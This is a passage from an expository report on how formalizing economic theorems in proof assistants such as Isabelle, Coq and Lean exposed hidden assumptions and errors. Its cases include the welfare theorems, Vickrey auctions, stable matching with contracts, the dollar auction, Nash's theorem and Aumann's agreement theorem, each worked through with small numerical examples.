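Whether the theorem needs the condition on prices depends on how one defines feasibility. Suppose Ann is alone with one loaf and one bag of rubbish, and her utility is loaves minus bags. A loaf costs £1 and a bag costs −£1, so anyone who takes a bag receives £1. Her endowment is worth £0, so she can afford at most as many loaves as bags, and her utility cannot exceed zero. Keeping what she has gives her zero, so it is an equilibrium. If she may discard goods for free, this equilibrium is inefficient, because she would be better off with the loaf alone. Border rules out discarding by requiring a feasible allocation to use up every good exactly, and so needs no condition on prices.

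The formalization introduced the superfluous assumption in the last row of the table. Suppose Cleo always prefers more apples, and considers loaves only when two bundles have the same quantity of apples. No utility function can represent her ranking. Each quantity of apples would need its own interval of utilities, and these intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more quantities than fractions. The welfare theorem still applies to Cleo, since a sliver more apple always makes her better off. Hammond's proof covers her because it uses rankings directly.

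A third difference concerns the consumption set. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2021) comment in *First Welfare Theorem*, the Isabelle files behind the paper, that the theorem needs no particular limits on this set. The formal condition, however, is that the set contains every bundle, including those with negative quantities. As stated, the theorem therefore leaves out the ordinary case in which people can't consume negative quantities. A separate file covers that case, but it again requires the consumption set to be closed and convex.

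This is a mild translation error, because the general theorem follows from the formal one by a short argument. We can rescale each person's utilities so that all possible bundles score between 0 and 1, and give the impossible bundles negative utilities that rise with the quantities in them. Nobody will then choose an impossible bundle when they can afford a possible one, and local non-satiation still holds, so the formal theorem applies. As with Li's continuity axiom, only a reader can notice the mismatch.

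### What a superfluous assumption costs

The first welfare theorem does not require convexity, so it also covers industries with large fixed costs, such as railways. Their production sets are not convex, because half the inputs may produce nothing. A competitive equilibrium may not exist in markets with such firms, but any that does exist is efficient, provided the theorem's other conditions hold. A reader who thinks the theorem requires convexity may wrongly conclude that such an equilibrium could be inefficient.

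Economists assume convexity in these models because they also want to prove that an equilibrium exists, and to prove the second welfare theorem, by which any efficient allocation can become an equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of wealth. Hammond's example of what can go wrong without convexity is a firm that must use a minimum amount of input before it produces anything. If it produced the efficient amount, the firm would make a loss at the prices that suit consumers, so it would rather shut down.

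Some non-convex economies have equilibria, as Ann and Ben's did when each cared only about their larger quantity, so dropping convexity extends the theorem to real cases. If none had equilibria, dropping it would gain little, because the theorem is about equilibria and would hold for those economies only vacuously.

Accounts of the theorem also differ in which conditions they mention. The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) introduce it with the conditions that every relevant good has a market with publicly known prices and that everyone behaves competitively. Kaliszyk and Parsert list neither as an assumption, because both are part of their definition of equilibrium. They also don't need to list the absence of externalities, such as a neighbour's smoke, because each utility function in their model takes only the person's own bundle as input. The list of formal hypotheses therefore omits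 some of the conditions that matter most in real markets, and readers have to look for them in the definitions.

The theorem holds under a weaker assumption than local non-satiation. Step 2 uses local non-satiation only for bundles that cost less than the person can spend, so people could be satiated by bundles they can't afford. *Welfare*, a chapter of a graduate macroeconomics textbook, calls local non-satiation the weakest assumption under which the theorem holds. It also describes the condition as always wanting slightly more of some good, which is stronger than the definition, since a person who only wants less noise can also satisfy it.

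For example, suppose Ann has no use for more than 4 of each good, but 4 of her 10 apples now belong to Ben. At £1 an item, Ann can have 3 apples and 3 loaves, while Ben has 7 of each. This equilibrium is efficient because Ann has a use for everything she can afford.

Whether satiation causes inefficiency can therefore depend on who owns what. *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics* makes this objection to the usual claim that the theorem holds for any distribution of wealth. It questions the assumption that nobody in the United States would be satiated even if they owned half of the nation's wealth.

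## Auctions and matching: ties, lone bidders and an unstated condition on choice

Unlike buyers in the first welfare theorem, who take prices as given, bidders in an auction determine the price themselves, so each has to decide whether to bid what the item is worth to them. William Vickrey answered this question in 1961 for the second-price auction described earlier. The ForMaRE project confirmed Vickrey's theorem by formalizing it, but first had to settle several details that economists usually leave open. A well-known theorem about matching doctors with hospitals had a more serious fault, a missing condition that it needed.

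### Vickrey's theorem with numbers

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest of the others' sealed bids. Vickrey's theorem is that bidding your true valuation is *weakly dominant*, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the other bidders do.

Suppose a painting is worth £10 to Ann. Her payoff is £10 minus the price if she wins and zero if she loses. The table shows her payoff from three possible bids.

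| Highest rival bid | Ann bids £5 | Ann bids £10 | Ann bids £13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £5 or 0 (tie) | £5 | £5 |
| £7 | 0 | £3 | £3 |
| £10 | 0 | 0 (tie) | 0 |
| £12 | 0 | 0 | −£2 |

The truthful bid is at least as good as the others in every row. Ann can miss a bargain by bidding too little or buy at a loss by bidding too much. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does.

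The general proof has four cases. Let v be Ann's valuation and m the highest rival bid.

1. If the truthful bid wins, then m is at most v, and her payoff is v − m, which is not negative. Any other winning bid costs the same and has the same payoff (case 1a), and any losing bid has a payoff of zero (case 1b).
2. If the truthful bid loses, her payoff is zero, and m is at least v. Another bid that wins costs m, so its payoff v − m is at most zero (case 2a), and another losing bid changes nothing (case 2b).

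If everyone bids truthfully, the highest bidder also has the highest valuation. The painting then goes to someone who values it most, so the auction is efficient.

### Ties

Maskin compares bids instead in his six-sentence proof, which Kerber and colleagues reprint. He asserts that bidding too little changes the outcome for a bidder only if the highest rival bid is strictly between her bid and her valuation. Kerber and colleagues object that he gives no argument for this. The claim isn't quite true when bids tie. In the first row of the table, Ann values a painting at £10 but bids £5 against a rival bid of £5. The rival bid is not strictly between her bid and her valuation, yet she may lose the painting, which she would have won by bidding truthfully. Such a tie can only hurt her, so the theorem still holds, but the proof is missing a case.

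Lange and colleagues first expanded Maskin's proof into nine cases, sorted by how the bids compare. These were easy on paper but tedious in Isabelle, so they regrouped the cases into the four above, sorted by who wins. Ties then need no separate treatment, because "at most" and "at least" already include equality.

Ties also make the phrase "second-highest bid" ambiguous. With bids of £12, £12 and £4, it could mean £12, the highest bid other than the winner's, or £4, the next lower amount. The theorem is false under the second reading. If Ben bids £12 and Cleo £4, Ann gets nothing by bidding her true value of £10, but by bidding £12 she ties with Ben and might win the painting for £4.

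### One outcome for every set of bids

If Ann and Ben both bid £8, the rules allow either of them to win. Ann's payoff is £2 if she wins and zero if she loses, so the bids alone do not determine it. Economists nevertheless write a bidder's payoff as u(b), as if it depended only on the list of bids b. Lange and colleagues call this notation standard but formally misleading.

A function has exactly one output for each input, so formalizing the auction as a function requires choosing a rule for breaking ties. The Isabelle theorem that Kerber and colleagues print instead uses a relation, a set of pairs, each made up of some bids and an outcome they permit. It requires every permitted outcome of a truthful bid to be at least as good for the bidder as every permitted outcome of any other bid. The theorem therefore covers any way of choosing between tied bidders, such as tossing a coin or going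 by alphabetical order.

A relation has the disadvantage that some lists of bids might have no permitted outcome. The dominance condition then holds trivially, like the earlier claim that every "supreme" number is even. A separate proof is therefore needed that every list of bids has an outcome. Lange and colleagues report that, on paper, it was not immediately obvious that exactly one participant wins or that the outcome is a function of the bids.

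Their own paper version contains a small slip of this kind. It defines an efficient auction as one that maximizes the total value to the winners, then restates this for a single item as the condition that any winner has the highest valuation. An auction with no winner satisfies the restated condition but wastes the item. Vickrey's theorem is unaffected because the definition of a second-price auction includes a winner.

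By 2015, Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat had used Isabelle to prove properties of a more complicated auction, the combinatorial Vickrey auction, in which people bid on bundles of goods, such as radio licences for several regions. According to Kerber and colleagues, the proof shows that for any bids, the auction produces exactly one outcome, allocates only available goods and never charges a negative price. Caminati and colleagues specified the auction both in ordinary mathematical terms and as a step-by-step procedure, and proved that the two agree. For example, the ordinary definition of the highest bid is a bid at least as large as all the others, while the procedure compares the first bid with the highest of the rest. Isabelle can turn the procedure into executable code, which helps to prevent errors when an auction designer's rules become software.

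The Isabelle theorem requires at least two bidders, but this condition is unnecessary if a lone bidder pays nothing, because every bid then wins at the same price. The paper version unnecessarily numbers the bidders from 1 to n, whereas the Isabelle and Mizar versions allow any finite set of numbers as labels.

None of these details affected whether Vickrey's theorem was true, but poor auction design can have much larger consequences. Lange and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who blamed bad design for the low revenue from some European mobile phone spectrum auctions in 2000. Those auctions raised €20 per person, compared with €600 in other countries.

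### Comparing four proof assistants

Lange and colleagues formalized Vickrey's theorem from scratch in four systems to find out which would suit auction designers. The designers they consulted wanted ready-made definitions of basic concepts that they could extend to new auctions without becoming experts in the software. In Isabelle and Mizar, the user writes most of the proof and the program checks it. Theorema and CASL, a specification language connected to several automated provers, search for proofs automatically, but users still had to break the theorem into smaller lemmas. For each system, at least one member of the team knew it well.

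| System | Time to check the proof | Formal text relative to paper version | Notation | Can search for counterexamples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | A few seconds | 1.3 times as long | Closer to a programming language | Yes |
| Mizar | A few seconds | 1.7 times as long | Plain keyboard characters | No |
| CASL | About an hour | 1.5 times as long | Closer to a programming language | Yes |
| Theorema | Proof unfinished | Not measured | Closest to a textbook | No |

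The length ratios compare compressed files. They are lower than the typical ratio of about 4 because the team first wrote an unusually detailed paper proof.

No system met all the requirements. Theorema had the notation that auction designers found most accessible, but its new version still lacked some of the inference rules needed to complete the proof. Isabelle had an active user community and a tool for finding counterexamples, which can keep users from trying to prove something false. The comparison used only one short theorem, and some of the team had helped develop the systems they were rating. The software has also changed since 2013.

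The team also noticed an easy way to make a translation error. A section of a CASL file can begin by declaring shared variables, such as "for all bidders i and j". If a user then pastes an expression about j into an axiom that should only concern i, CASL accepts the axiom even though its meaning has changed.

Emmanuel Tadjouddine and colleagues had already checked the dominance claim with a model checker, a program that examines every state of a finite system. Bids can take infinitely many values, so the team recorded only whether a bid was above, equal to or below the bidder's valuation. Kerber and colleagues report that the check took a quarter of a second for any number of bidders, but that it relied on a proof done by hand that the simplification was safe.

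### A miscopied case in pillage games

Before working on auctions, Kerber and Rowat studied a model of theft. Kerber, Rowat and Windsteiger (2011), in *Using Theorema in the Formalization of Theoretical Economics*, describe how formalizing some results about this model exposed a fault in a summary of them.

In a pillage game, agents divide a fixed amount of wealth, and stronger groups can take it from weaker ones. A new division can replace the old one if the agents who gain are together more powerful than those who lose. Suppose three agents have a total wealth of 1, and a group's power is its wealth plus 2 for each member. Two agents then always overpower the third, because a pair has a power of at least 4 and a single agent has at most 3.

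A stable set is a set of divisions in which none can replace another, but every division outside the set can be replaced by one inside it. In this game, the three even splits between two agents, (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), form a stable set. In any other division, at least two agents have less than ½, and together they can take enough to have ½ each. One even split can't replace another, because an agent with nothing would have to take ½ from an agent who has ½ and is more powerful.

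Kerber and Rowat had worked out by hand what the stable set is for a large class of three-agent games, where it can contain up to 15 divisions, and summarized the answer as an algorithm. Nobody had tried to verify the algorithm, but running it on examples in Theorema revealed a copying error in its last case, which covers games like the one above, where two agents with no wealth can overpower one who has everything. The lemma behind this case was correct, so the error affected the algorithm but no theorem.

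The formalization also exposed an ambiguous definition. The core is the set of divisions that no other division can replace. The paper characterized it by the condition that agent i has wealth exactly when i alone is at least as powerful as everyone else together, but didn't specify whether this should hold for *some* agent or for *every* agent. Kerber, Rowat and Windsteiger first entered "some", a translation error they discovered when they used the definition. In the example, (½, ½, 0) meets the condition for the third agent, who has no wealth and is weaker than the other two together. It is not in the core, because the first agent has wealth but cannot defend it against the other two, whose combined power is 4½ against 2½.

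People working by hand had found larger errors in this field. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every game in a certain broad class has a stable set, but William Lucas found a counterexample almost 25 years later. Kerber and colleagues call this belief a conjecture, so it does not count as a false theorem. Maskin, however, claimed in 2003 that certain properties of a three-player game extend to more players, and Geoffroy de Clippel and Roberto Serrano found counterexamples.

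### Stable matching with contracts

In a matching market, both sides choose. A matching of doctors with hospitals is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner, and no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they have now. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists when each side ranks the other. In their method, deferred acceptance, doctors apply to their favourite hospitals, which provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice until no applications remain. The result is stable because a hospital that rejected a doctor has filled its places with doctors it prefers.

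In 2005, John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom extended this theory from pairs to contracts. A contract names a doctor, a hospital and terms such as the wage or the hours. Each doctor can sign at most one contract, but a hospital can sign several. Each hospital also has a choice function C, where C(Y) is the set of contracts it would sign if the contracts in Y were available. A set of contracts is stable if it meets two conditions:

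- Nobody would rather drop one of their contracts.
- No hospital and group of doctors would all choose a different set of contracts between them if it became available alongside the current ones.

Hatfield and Milgrom claimed that a stable set of contracts always exists if contracts are *substitutes* for every hospital, meaning that a hospital that rejects a contract still rejects it when more contracts become available. A hospital that wants a surgeon only if it can also hire an anaesthetist violates this condition, because it rejects the surgeon's contract when it is the only one available but signs it when the anaesthetist's is available too.

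### The missing condition

Aygun and Sönmez (2013) showed in *Matching with Contracts* that the claim also needs a condition they call irrelevance of rejected contracts (IRC). It requires that removing a contract the hospital rejected never changes what the hospital signs. In symbols, if z is not in C(Y ∪ {z}), then C(Y) = C(Y ∪ {z}).

Aygun (2014), in *Three Essays on Matching with Contracts*, gives an example with one hospital, two doctors and three contracts. Suppose Ann can work days or nights and prefers days, while Ben has only one possible contract. Both would rather have a job than not. The hospital chooses as follows:

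| Available contracts | What the hospital signs |
|---|---|
| Any one contract | That contract |
| Ann on days, Ann on nights | Ann on days |
| Ann on days, Ben | Ben |
| Ann on nights, Ben | Ann on nights |
| All three | Nothing |

Contracts are substitutes for this hospital, because nothing it rejects from a pair becomes acceptable when all three are available. But IRC fails, because removing a rejected contract changes the hospital's choice. It rejects Ann's day contract when all three are available, but if that contract is removed, it switches to hiring her for nights.

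No set of contracts is stable:

| Current contracts | What upsets them |
|---|---|
| None | Ann and the hospital agree on days |
| Ann on days | The hospital replaces Ann with Ben |
| Ben | The hospital replaces Ben with Ann on nights |
| Ann on nights | Ann and the hospital switch to days |
| Ann on days and Ben | The hospital drops Ann |
| Ann on nights and Ben | The hospital drops Ben |

Deferred acceptance fails here too. Ann offers to work days, and the hospital rejects her when Ben applies. She then offers to work nights, and the hospital rejects Ben. Ann ends up on nights, although she and the hospital would both prefer days. The usual proof of stability fails because the hospital now wants a contract it rejected earlier. In another version of the method, hospitals can return to any earlier offer. The hospital then chooses from all three contracts and signs none of them, which is also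 unstable.

IRC rules out this hospital. Under IRC, removing a contract that the hospital rejected cannot change what it signs, and no choice from all three contracts is consistent with all three pairs in the table. For example, if the hospital signed Ben when all three contracts were available, it would also have to sign Ben when the only alternative was Ann on nights, which contradicts the table.

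### Why the condition was easy to miss

If a hospital strictly ranks all the sets of contracts it could sign and always picks the best available, IRC holds automatically. When it rejects a contract z, its best available set does not contain z, so that set is still available and still the best after z is removed.

Hatfield and Milgrom assumed strict rankings for doctors but not for hospitals. Yet they treated a hospital's best set as unique, which it may not be if the ranking has ties. Aygun describes two ways to resolve this. One is to assume that hospitals also have strict rankings, which makes IRC true but covers fewer hospitals. The other is to start from choice functions and state IRC explicitly. Without IRC, a hospital indifferent between all sets of contracts could choose in any way, including the way in the example. Aygun prefers to state the condition, partly because many applications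 do not assume strict rankings.

The fault carried over to later work. In 2010, Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima introduced weaker versions of the substitutes condition that cover markets the original does not, such as the assignment of US Army cadets to branches of the service. According to Aygun, six of the seven theorems in that paper fail without IRC. Adding IRC restores them all, along with the results of the 2005 paper.

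Many applications were never at risk because IRC holds whenever contracts are substitutes for a hospital and the hospital never signs fewer contracts when more are available, a condition called the law of aggregate demand. Suppose the hospital rejects contract z. If z is removed, substitutability implies that the hospital still signs every contract it signed before. It cannot sign any others, because it would then be signing more contracts from a smaller set. The hospital in the example violates the law of aggregate demand because it signs one contract when offered any two but none when offered all three. However, this argument needs the original substitutes condition, and many newer applications satisfy only a weaker one. The cadet market is one of these, but it satisfies IRC anyway.

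On the scale used here, IRC is a hidden assumption. The theorem is false for choice functions in general, but most of the intended applications satisfy the missing condition, and stating it takes one line. If Hatfield and Milgrom had said that hospitals have strict rankings, the theorem would have been correct as stated.

### Gammie's formalization

Peter Gammie, who also formalized Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem, took up this literature in *Stable Matching* (Gammie, 2016), an Isabelle project that includes executable algorithms for finding stable matchings. Its file *Theory Contracts* follows the 2005 paper but represents each hospital by a choice function, so IRC does not hold automatically.

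The paper's first theorem describes stable sets using the set D of contracts available to doctors and the set H of contracts available to hospitals. D must consist of every contract that hospitals do not reject when choosing from H, and H must consist of every contract that doctors do not reject when choosing from D. The theorem states that the contracts in both D and H then form a stable set, and that every stable set arises from such a pair.

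Ann and Ben's example disproves the first half. Let H contain all three contracts and D none. The hospital rejects everything in H, so D should be empty, and the doctors have nothing to reject, so H should contain everything. The two sets have no contracts in common, so the theorem implies that having no contracts is stable. But Ann and the hospital would agree on days.

*Theory Contracts* contains unfinished attempts to prove both halves. The commentary on the first includes the remark "We run out of steam". Under a heading to the effect that the theorem does not hold, Gammie then adds another example from Aygun and Sönmez, in which two doctors have two contracts each and the hospital signs nothing if three or more contracts are available. Two sets of contracts are stable, but neither arises from a pair of sets D and H, so the second half is false too. The file refers to a later proof of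 that half under stronger assumptions.

Aygun and Sönmez, whose 2012 working paper Gammie cites, found this fault by examining the published argument, not by using Isabelle. Formalizing Vickrey's theorem, by contrast, made Lange and colleagues decide what to do about a lone bidder. The difference may be partly because economists use the matching theorem to study new markets, where the missing condition can matter, whereas few people need to know what happens in an auction with one bidder.

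Kerber and colleagues think a proof assistant would probably have caught this fault. Gammie's unfinished proofs support that view, because they could not be completed without IRC. If Gammie had instead represented hospitals by strict rankings, Isabelle would have accepted a proof of IRC from those rankings, and nothing would have seemed to be missing. But strictness would then have been an explicit formal assumption, which a reader could compare with the 2005 paper.

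## Games: what backward induction assumes about finiteness and preferences

In a sequential game such as chess, players take turns and can see the earlier moves. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last moves and works back to the first. When computer scientists formalized the method in Coq in the 2000s, they found that it requires less of players' preferences than economists usually assume. The method also requires the game to be finite, and ignoring that condition can lead to wrong conclusions.

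### Backward induction on a small tree

Suppose Ann moves first and can either end the game or pass the move to Ben, who then goes left or right.

| Moves | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ends the game | £2 | £2 |
| Ann passes, Ben goes left | £1 | £0 |
| Ann passes, Ben goes right | £3 | £1 |

Backward induction starts with Ben, who would go right because £1 is better than nothing. Ann can predict this, so she passes and gets £3 instead of £2.

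A strategy specifies what a player would do at every turn they might have. In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The backward induction solution is a Nash equilibrium, but the game has another, in which Ann ends the game because Ben plans to go left. Given that plan, Ann would get only £1 by passing, and Ben loses nothing by it because he never has to carry it out. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such empty threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. In 1953, Harold Kuhn used backward induction to prove that every finite sequential game has a Nash equilibrium. The equilibria found by backward induction are also subgame perfect, a term Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965.

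### Preferences without cycles

René Vestergaard formalized part of Kuhn's theorem in Coq in 2006, for games with two options at every turn and whole-number payoffs. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, removed both restrictions. In this version, a game ends in an outcome, such as going to a concert, and each player strictly prefers some outcomes to others. These preferences need not be complete or transitive. Le Roux proved that three statements are equivalent:

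- No player's preferences contain a cycle, such as preferring the concert to the film, the film to home, and home to the concert.
- Every finite sequential game with these outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every finite sequential game with these outcomes has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Kuhn's theorem does not need the assumption that payoffs are numerical. Numerical payoffs rule out cycles in preferences, but they also make every two outcomes comparable, which the theorem does not require. For example, someone choosing between jobs may care about both pay and free time, and be unable to rank a job that pays more against one that leaves more time.

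Backward induction alone can select a strategy that is not a Nash equilibrium when a player's ranking of outcomes is incomplete. Suppose Ann prefers a film with free popcorn to the same film without it, but has no preference between either of these and a concert. She can take the plain film now, or wait and then choose between the concert and the film with popcorn. Backward induction may select the concert at the later turn, because she doesn't prefer the film with popcorn to it. It may then select the plain film at the first turn, because she doesn't prefer the concert to it. But she would do better by waiting and choosing the film with popcorn, so this strategy is not a Nash equilibrium. With complete rankings, backward induction and subgame perfection select the same strategies, so it is easy to overlook that their definitions differ.

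Le Roux's proof that equilibria exist adds a step before backward induction and another after it:

1. Put all the outcomes in the game into a single order that respects the player's preferences, such as concert, film with popcorn, plain film. This is always possible if there are no cycles. Do the same for each player.
2. Apply backward induction to these complete orders, which gives a subgame perfect equilibrium.
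3. Remove the preferences that step 1 added. The equilibrium survives because players change strategy only to get something they prefer, and they now have fewer such preferences.

Conversely, suppose a player's preferences contain a cycle, and consider a game in which that player makes a single choice between all the outcomes in it. Whichever one they choose, they prefer another, so this game has no equilibrium. Other games may still have an equilibrium, for example if they offer only some of the outcomes in the cycle.

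Thomas Krieger had already noticed in 2003 that backward induction can fail when players have several criteria. He proved that equilibria still exist in such games, but apparently used probabilities and Nash's theorem on simultaneous games. Le Roux's proof uses neither, and Coq can run it as an algorithm if a procedure can determine whether a player prefers one outcome to another.

### The dollar auction

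The economist Martin Shubik introduced the dollar auction in 1971. In one version, Ann and Ben take turns putting $1 into a hat, starting with Ann. The first to refuse loses, and the other wins a prize worth, say, $10. Neither gets any money back.

Suppose Ann and Ben have each already paid $20. If Ann quits, she is down $20. If she pays another dollar and Ben then quits, she wins the $10 prize and is down only $11. Ben faces a similar choice on his turn, so both may keep paying long after each has spent more than the prize is worth.

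Many authors have called this escalation irrational. According to *Intelligent escalation and the principle of relativity* (2015), the usual argument is to cut the auction off at some finite point and apply backward induction, which shows that the players should never start. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, objects that an auction without a limit has no last move from which to begin the induction. The argument therefore applies a conclusion about finite games to an infinite one.

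Lescanne proved in Coq that the infinite auction has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which Ann always quits and Ben always bids. We can check this by hand:

- *Ann's turn, when each has paid n dollars.* If she quits, her payoff is −n. If she bids k more times before quitting, Ben matches every bid and her payoff is −(n + k), which is worse.
- *Ben's turn, when Ann has paid n + 1 dollars and he has paid n.* If he quits, his payoff is −n. If he bids, Ann quits next and his payoff is 10 − (n + 1) = 9 − n, which is better.

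The same reasoning works with the roles reversed, so it is also an equilibrium for Ann always to bid and Ben always to quit. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (Abramsky and Winschel, 2012) separately proves that both pairs of strategies are equilibria if the prize is worth at least $1. The proof does not need the common assumption that later payoffs count for less.

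The formal proofs use *coinduction*, a method for reasoning about infinite objects. Lescanne assumes that the pair of strategies is an equilibrium from the next round onwards and proves that it is one from the current round. Coq prevents circular reasoning by allowing the assumption only for a strictly later part of the game. The definition of subgame perfect equilibrium also requires that, from any point, the strategies eventually end the game, because otherwise there would be no payoffs to compare.

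Both players always quitting is not an equilibrium, because Ann would get nothing by quitting at the start but could win $9 by bidding once. Lescanne and Perrinel say in *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) that they believed it was an equilibrium until they failed to prove it in Coq.

Escalation can occur because each bid is part of one of the two equilibria. If Ann follows the equilibrium in which Ben quits, and Ben follows the one in which Ann quits, both bid forever. Lescanne calls this rational because every move belongs to a subgame perfect equilibrium. But the two strategies they follow do not together form such an equilibrium, because the game never ends. They satisfy the definition of Nash equilibrium in Lescanne and Perrinel's paper, but only vacuously, since its condition applies only to strategies that end the game.

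The result does not depend on rising costs. Lescanne (2013), in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, obtains it for a game in which the first player to quit gets 0 and the other gets 1. But some infinite games do not allow escalation. In one, Ann can end the game with £10 each, Ben can end it on the next turn with £9 for Ann and £13 for himself, Ann can then end it with £12 each, and so on without limit. Each player does better by stopping than by letting the other stop next. Lescanne found only one subgame perfect equilibrium in this game, in which both players stop at every turn.

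### Budgets, expectations and the meaning of "rational"

Real bidders have limited money. Shubik considered adding a spending limit but thought it would produce nothing interesting. Lescanne reports that later authors added one and concluded that both players should always quit, but the payoffs above give a different result.

Suppose Ann and Ben have $3 each. Once both have spent it, Ann has to quit, so Ben should make his third bid. Ann can foresee this, so she should not make her third bid. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so she should quit immediately, and Ben gets the prize for nothing. If Ann has $4 and Ben has $3, she can outlast him, so she should bid once and he should quit. A spending limit therefore prevents escalation by determining which of the two equilibria applies. Without a limit, backward induction gives no reason to choose either equilibrium.

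Lescanne accepts that escalation is irrational when resources are finite, and suggests that people escalate in experiments because nobody has mentioned a limit. A Coq proof cannot test this psychological hypothesis. But the calculation with budgets assumes that both players know whose money will run out first, and real bidders often don't know this.

Another objection is that Ann's hundredth bid follows an equilibrium in which Ben always quits, although he has just bid 99 times. Lescanne answers that she may expect him to quit *from now on*. His past bids do not logically exclude this, but they are evidence against it, and the model has no way to take such evidence into account. If both players keep bidding, each predicts every time that the other will quit, and is wrong every time.

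The argument also depends on calling a move rational whenever it belongs to some subgame perfect equilibrium. Lescanne and Perrinel cite the game theorist Robert Aumann in support. They mention that Joseph Halpern and Robert Stalnaker disagree, but do not discuss their objections. Lescanne concedes that a fully rational player would eventually stop believing in infinite resources.

The usual verdict that escalating in the dollar auction is irrational depends on a known limit on bids, which this report classifies as a hidden assumption. The theorem about finite games is unaffected. The Coq proof shows that the verdict does not follow without such a limit, but it does not show that people who escalate are behaving sensibly.

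### Nash's existence theorem

Backward induction does not work when players move simultaneously. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins £1 from Ben if the sides match, and he wins £1 from her if they don't. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players can randomize.

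Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, proved Nash's theorem in 4,768 lines. They derive it from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which concerns lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These lists form a shape called a simplex. Brouwer's theorem says that any continuous function f from a simplex to itself leaves some point unchanged. The proof has three steps:

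1. Cover the simplex with a grid of points. For each grid point x, the coordinates of x and f(x) both add up to 1, so f cannot lower every coordinate. Label x with one that f does not lower.
2. A theorem by Herbert Scarf about labelled finite sets guarantees a small cluster of grid points whose labels make up some set C, and whose coordinates outside C are close to zero. The proof counts such clusters and shows that their number is odd, so there must be at least one.
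3. As the grid gets finer, some of these clusters close in on a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are zero, and f lowers none of those in C. Since the coordinates of f(z) also add up to 1, f cannot raise any of them either, so f(z) = z.

To get from here to Nash's theorem, we define a function that makes each player more likely to choose any option that would do better than their current mixture. If Ben always shows heads and Ann shows heads half the time, she averages £0 but would get £1 by always showing heads. The function adds this gain of 1 to her probability of heads, then rescales the resulting 1½ for heads and ½ for tails to ¾ and ¼ so that they add up to 1.

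Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rescaling leaves some set of mixtures unchanged, and these mixtures are an equilibrium. If a player could still gain by switching to some option, the rescaling would reduce the probability of any option that offers no gain. The player must be using at least one such option, because the options in use cannot all do better than their own average, so the mixtures would change.

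Lyu and Li had to spell out how to break ties, because Scarf's theorem requires a strict order of the grid points for each coordinate and many points share the same value. They also had to handle a possible division by zero. They combine all the players' probabilities into one large simplex, and separating them again means dividing each player's coordinates by their sum. If that sum is zero, they first move the point towards the centre. Otherwise Lean would evaluate the division as 0, and the player's probabilities would not add up to 1.

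Their definition of a game also requires at least one player and at least one strategy for each player. The theorem needs each player to have a strategy, because a player without one cannot be part of any equilibrium. Requiring at least one player is unnecessary, because a game without players has a trivial equilibrium.

Lyu and Li report no corrections to the published proofs. They followed a 2019 version of Scarf's theorem by Nikolai Ivanov, so they confirmed Nash's theorem but did not check the 1950 paper line by line.

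Another Lean library, *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, also derives Nash's theorem from Brouwer's. It allows infinitely many outcomes if payoffs are bounded, but still requires finitely many strategies. With infinitely many strategies, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. However one player randomizes, the other can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. The finite theorem also doesn't cover games where players can submit any program and the programs read each other's code, because there are infinitely many programs.

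## Aumann's agreement theorem: a step stated in 1976 and proved in Lean in 2026

Under Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities are equal, even if each person has seen different evidence. Aumann proves this in one paragraph of *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) and calls the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. He asserts one step without proving it, but the proof isn't broken, contrary to a June 2026 report in *Fortune* that economists had been teaching a broken proof for 50 years.

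### Partitions, the meet and common knowledge

Suppose someone rolls a six-sided die out of sight. Ann learns only which pair contains the result: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Ben learns only which triple contains it: {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Each list is an *information partition*, a division of the possible states into non-overlapping cells. The person learns only which cell contains the true state.

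Ann *knows* an event if it includes her whole cell. If the roll is 1, her cell is {1, 2}, so she knows that the roll is at most 4, but not that it is odd.

An event is *common knowledge* if Ann and Ben both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell, and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis in 1969. Aumann's formal definition replaces the endless chain with a single test. The *meet* of Ann's and Ben's partitions is their finest common coarsening, the partition with the smallest possible cells that never splits a cell of either one. An event is common knowledge if it includes the whole cell of the meet containing the true state.

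You find that cell by starting with the roll and repeatedly adding every cell that overlaps what you already have. If the roll is 1, Ben's first triple adds 2 and 3, Ann's pair {3, 4} adds 4, and Ben's second triple adds 5 and 6. The meet therefore has only one cell, and Ann and Ben can commonly know only that the roll is between 1 and 6.

With a twelve-sided die, Ann has six pairs and Ben has four triples. The same steps lead from 1 to 6 and then stop, because a pair and a triple both end at 6. The meet has two cells, 1–6 and 7–12. If the roll is 1, it is common knowledge that the roll is at most 6, and the endless chain gives the same answer:

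| Statement about an event E, when the roll is 1 | Numbers that E must include |
|---|---|
| Ann knows E | 1–2 |
| Ann knows that Ben knows E | 1–3 |
| Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows E | 1–4 |
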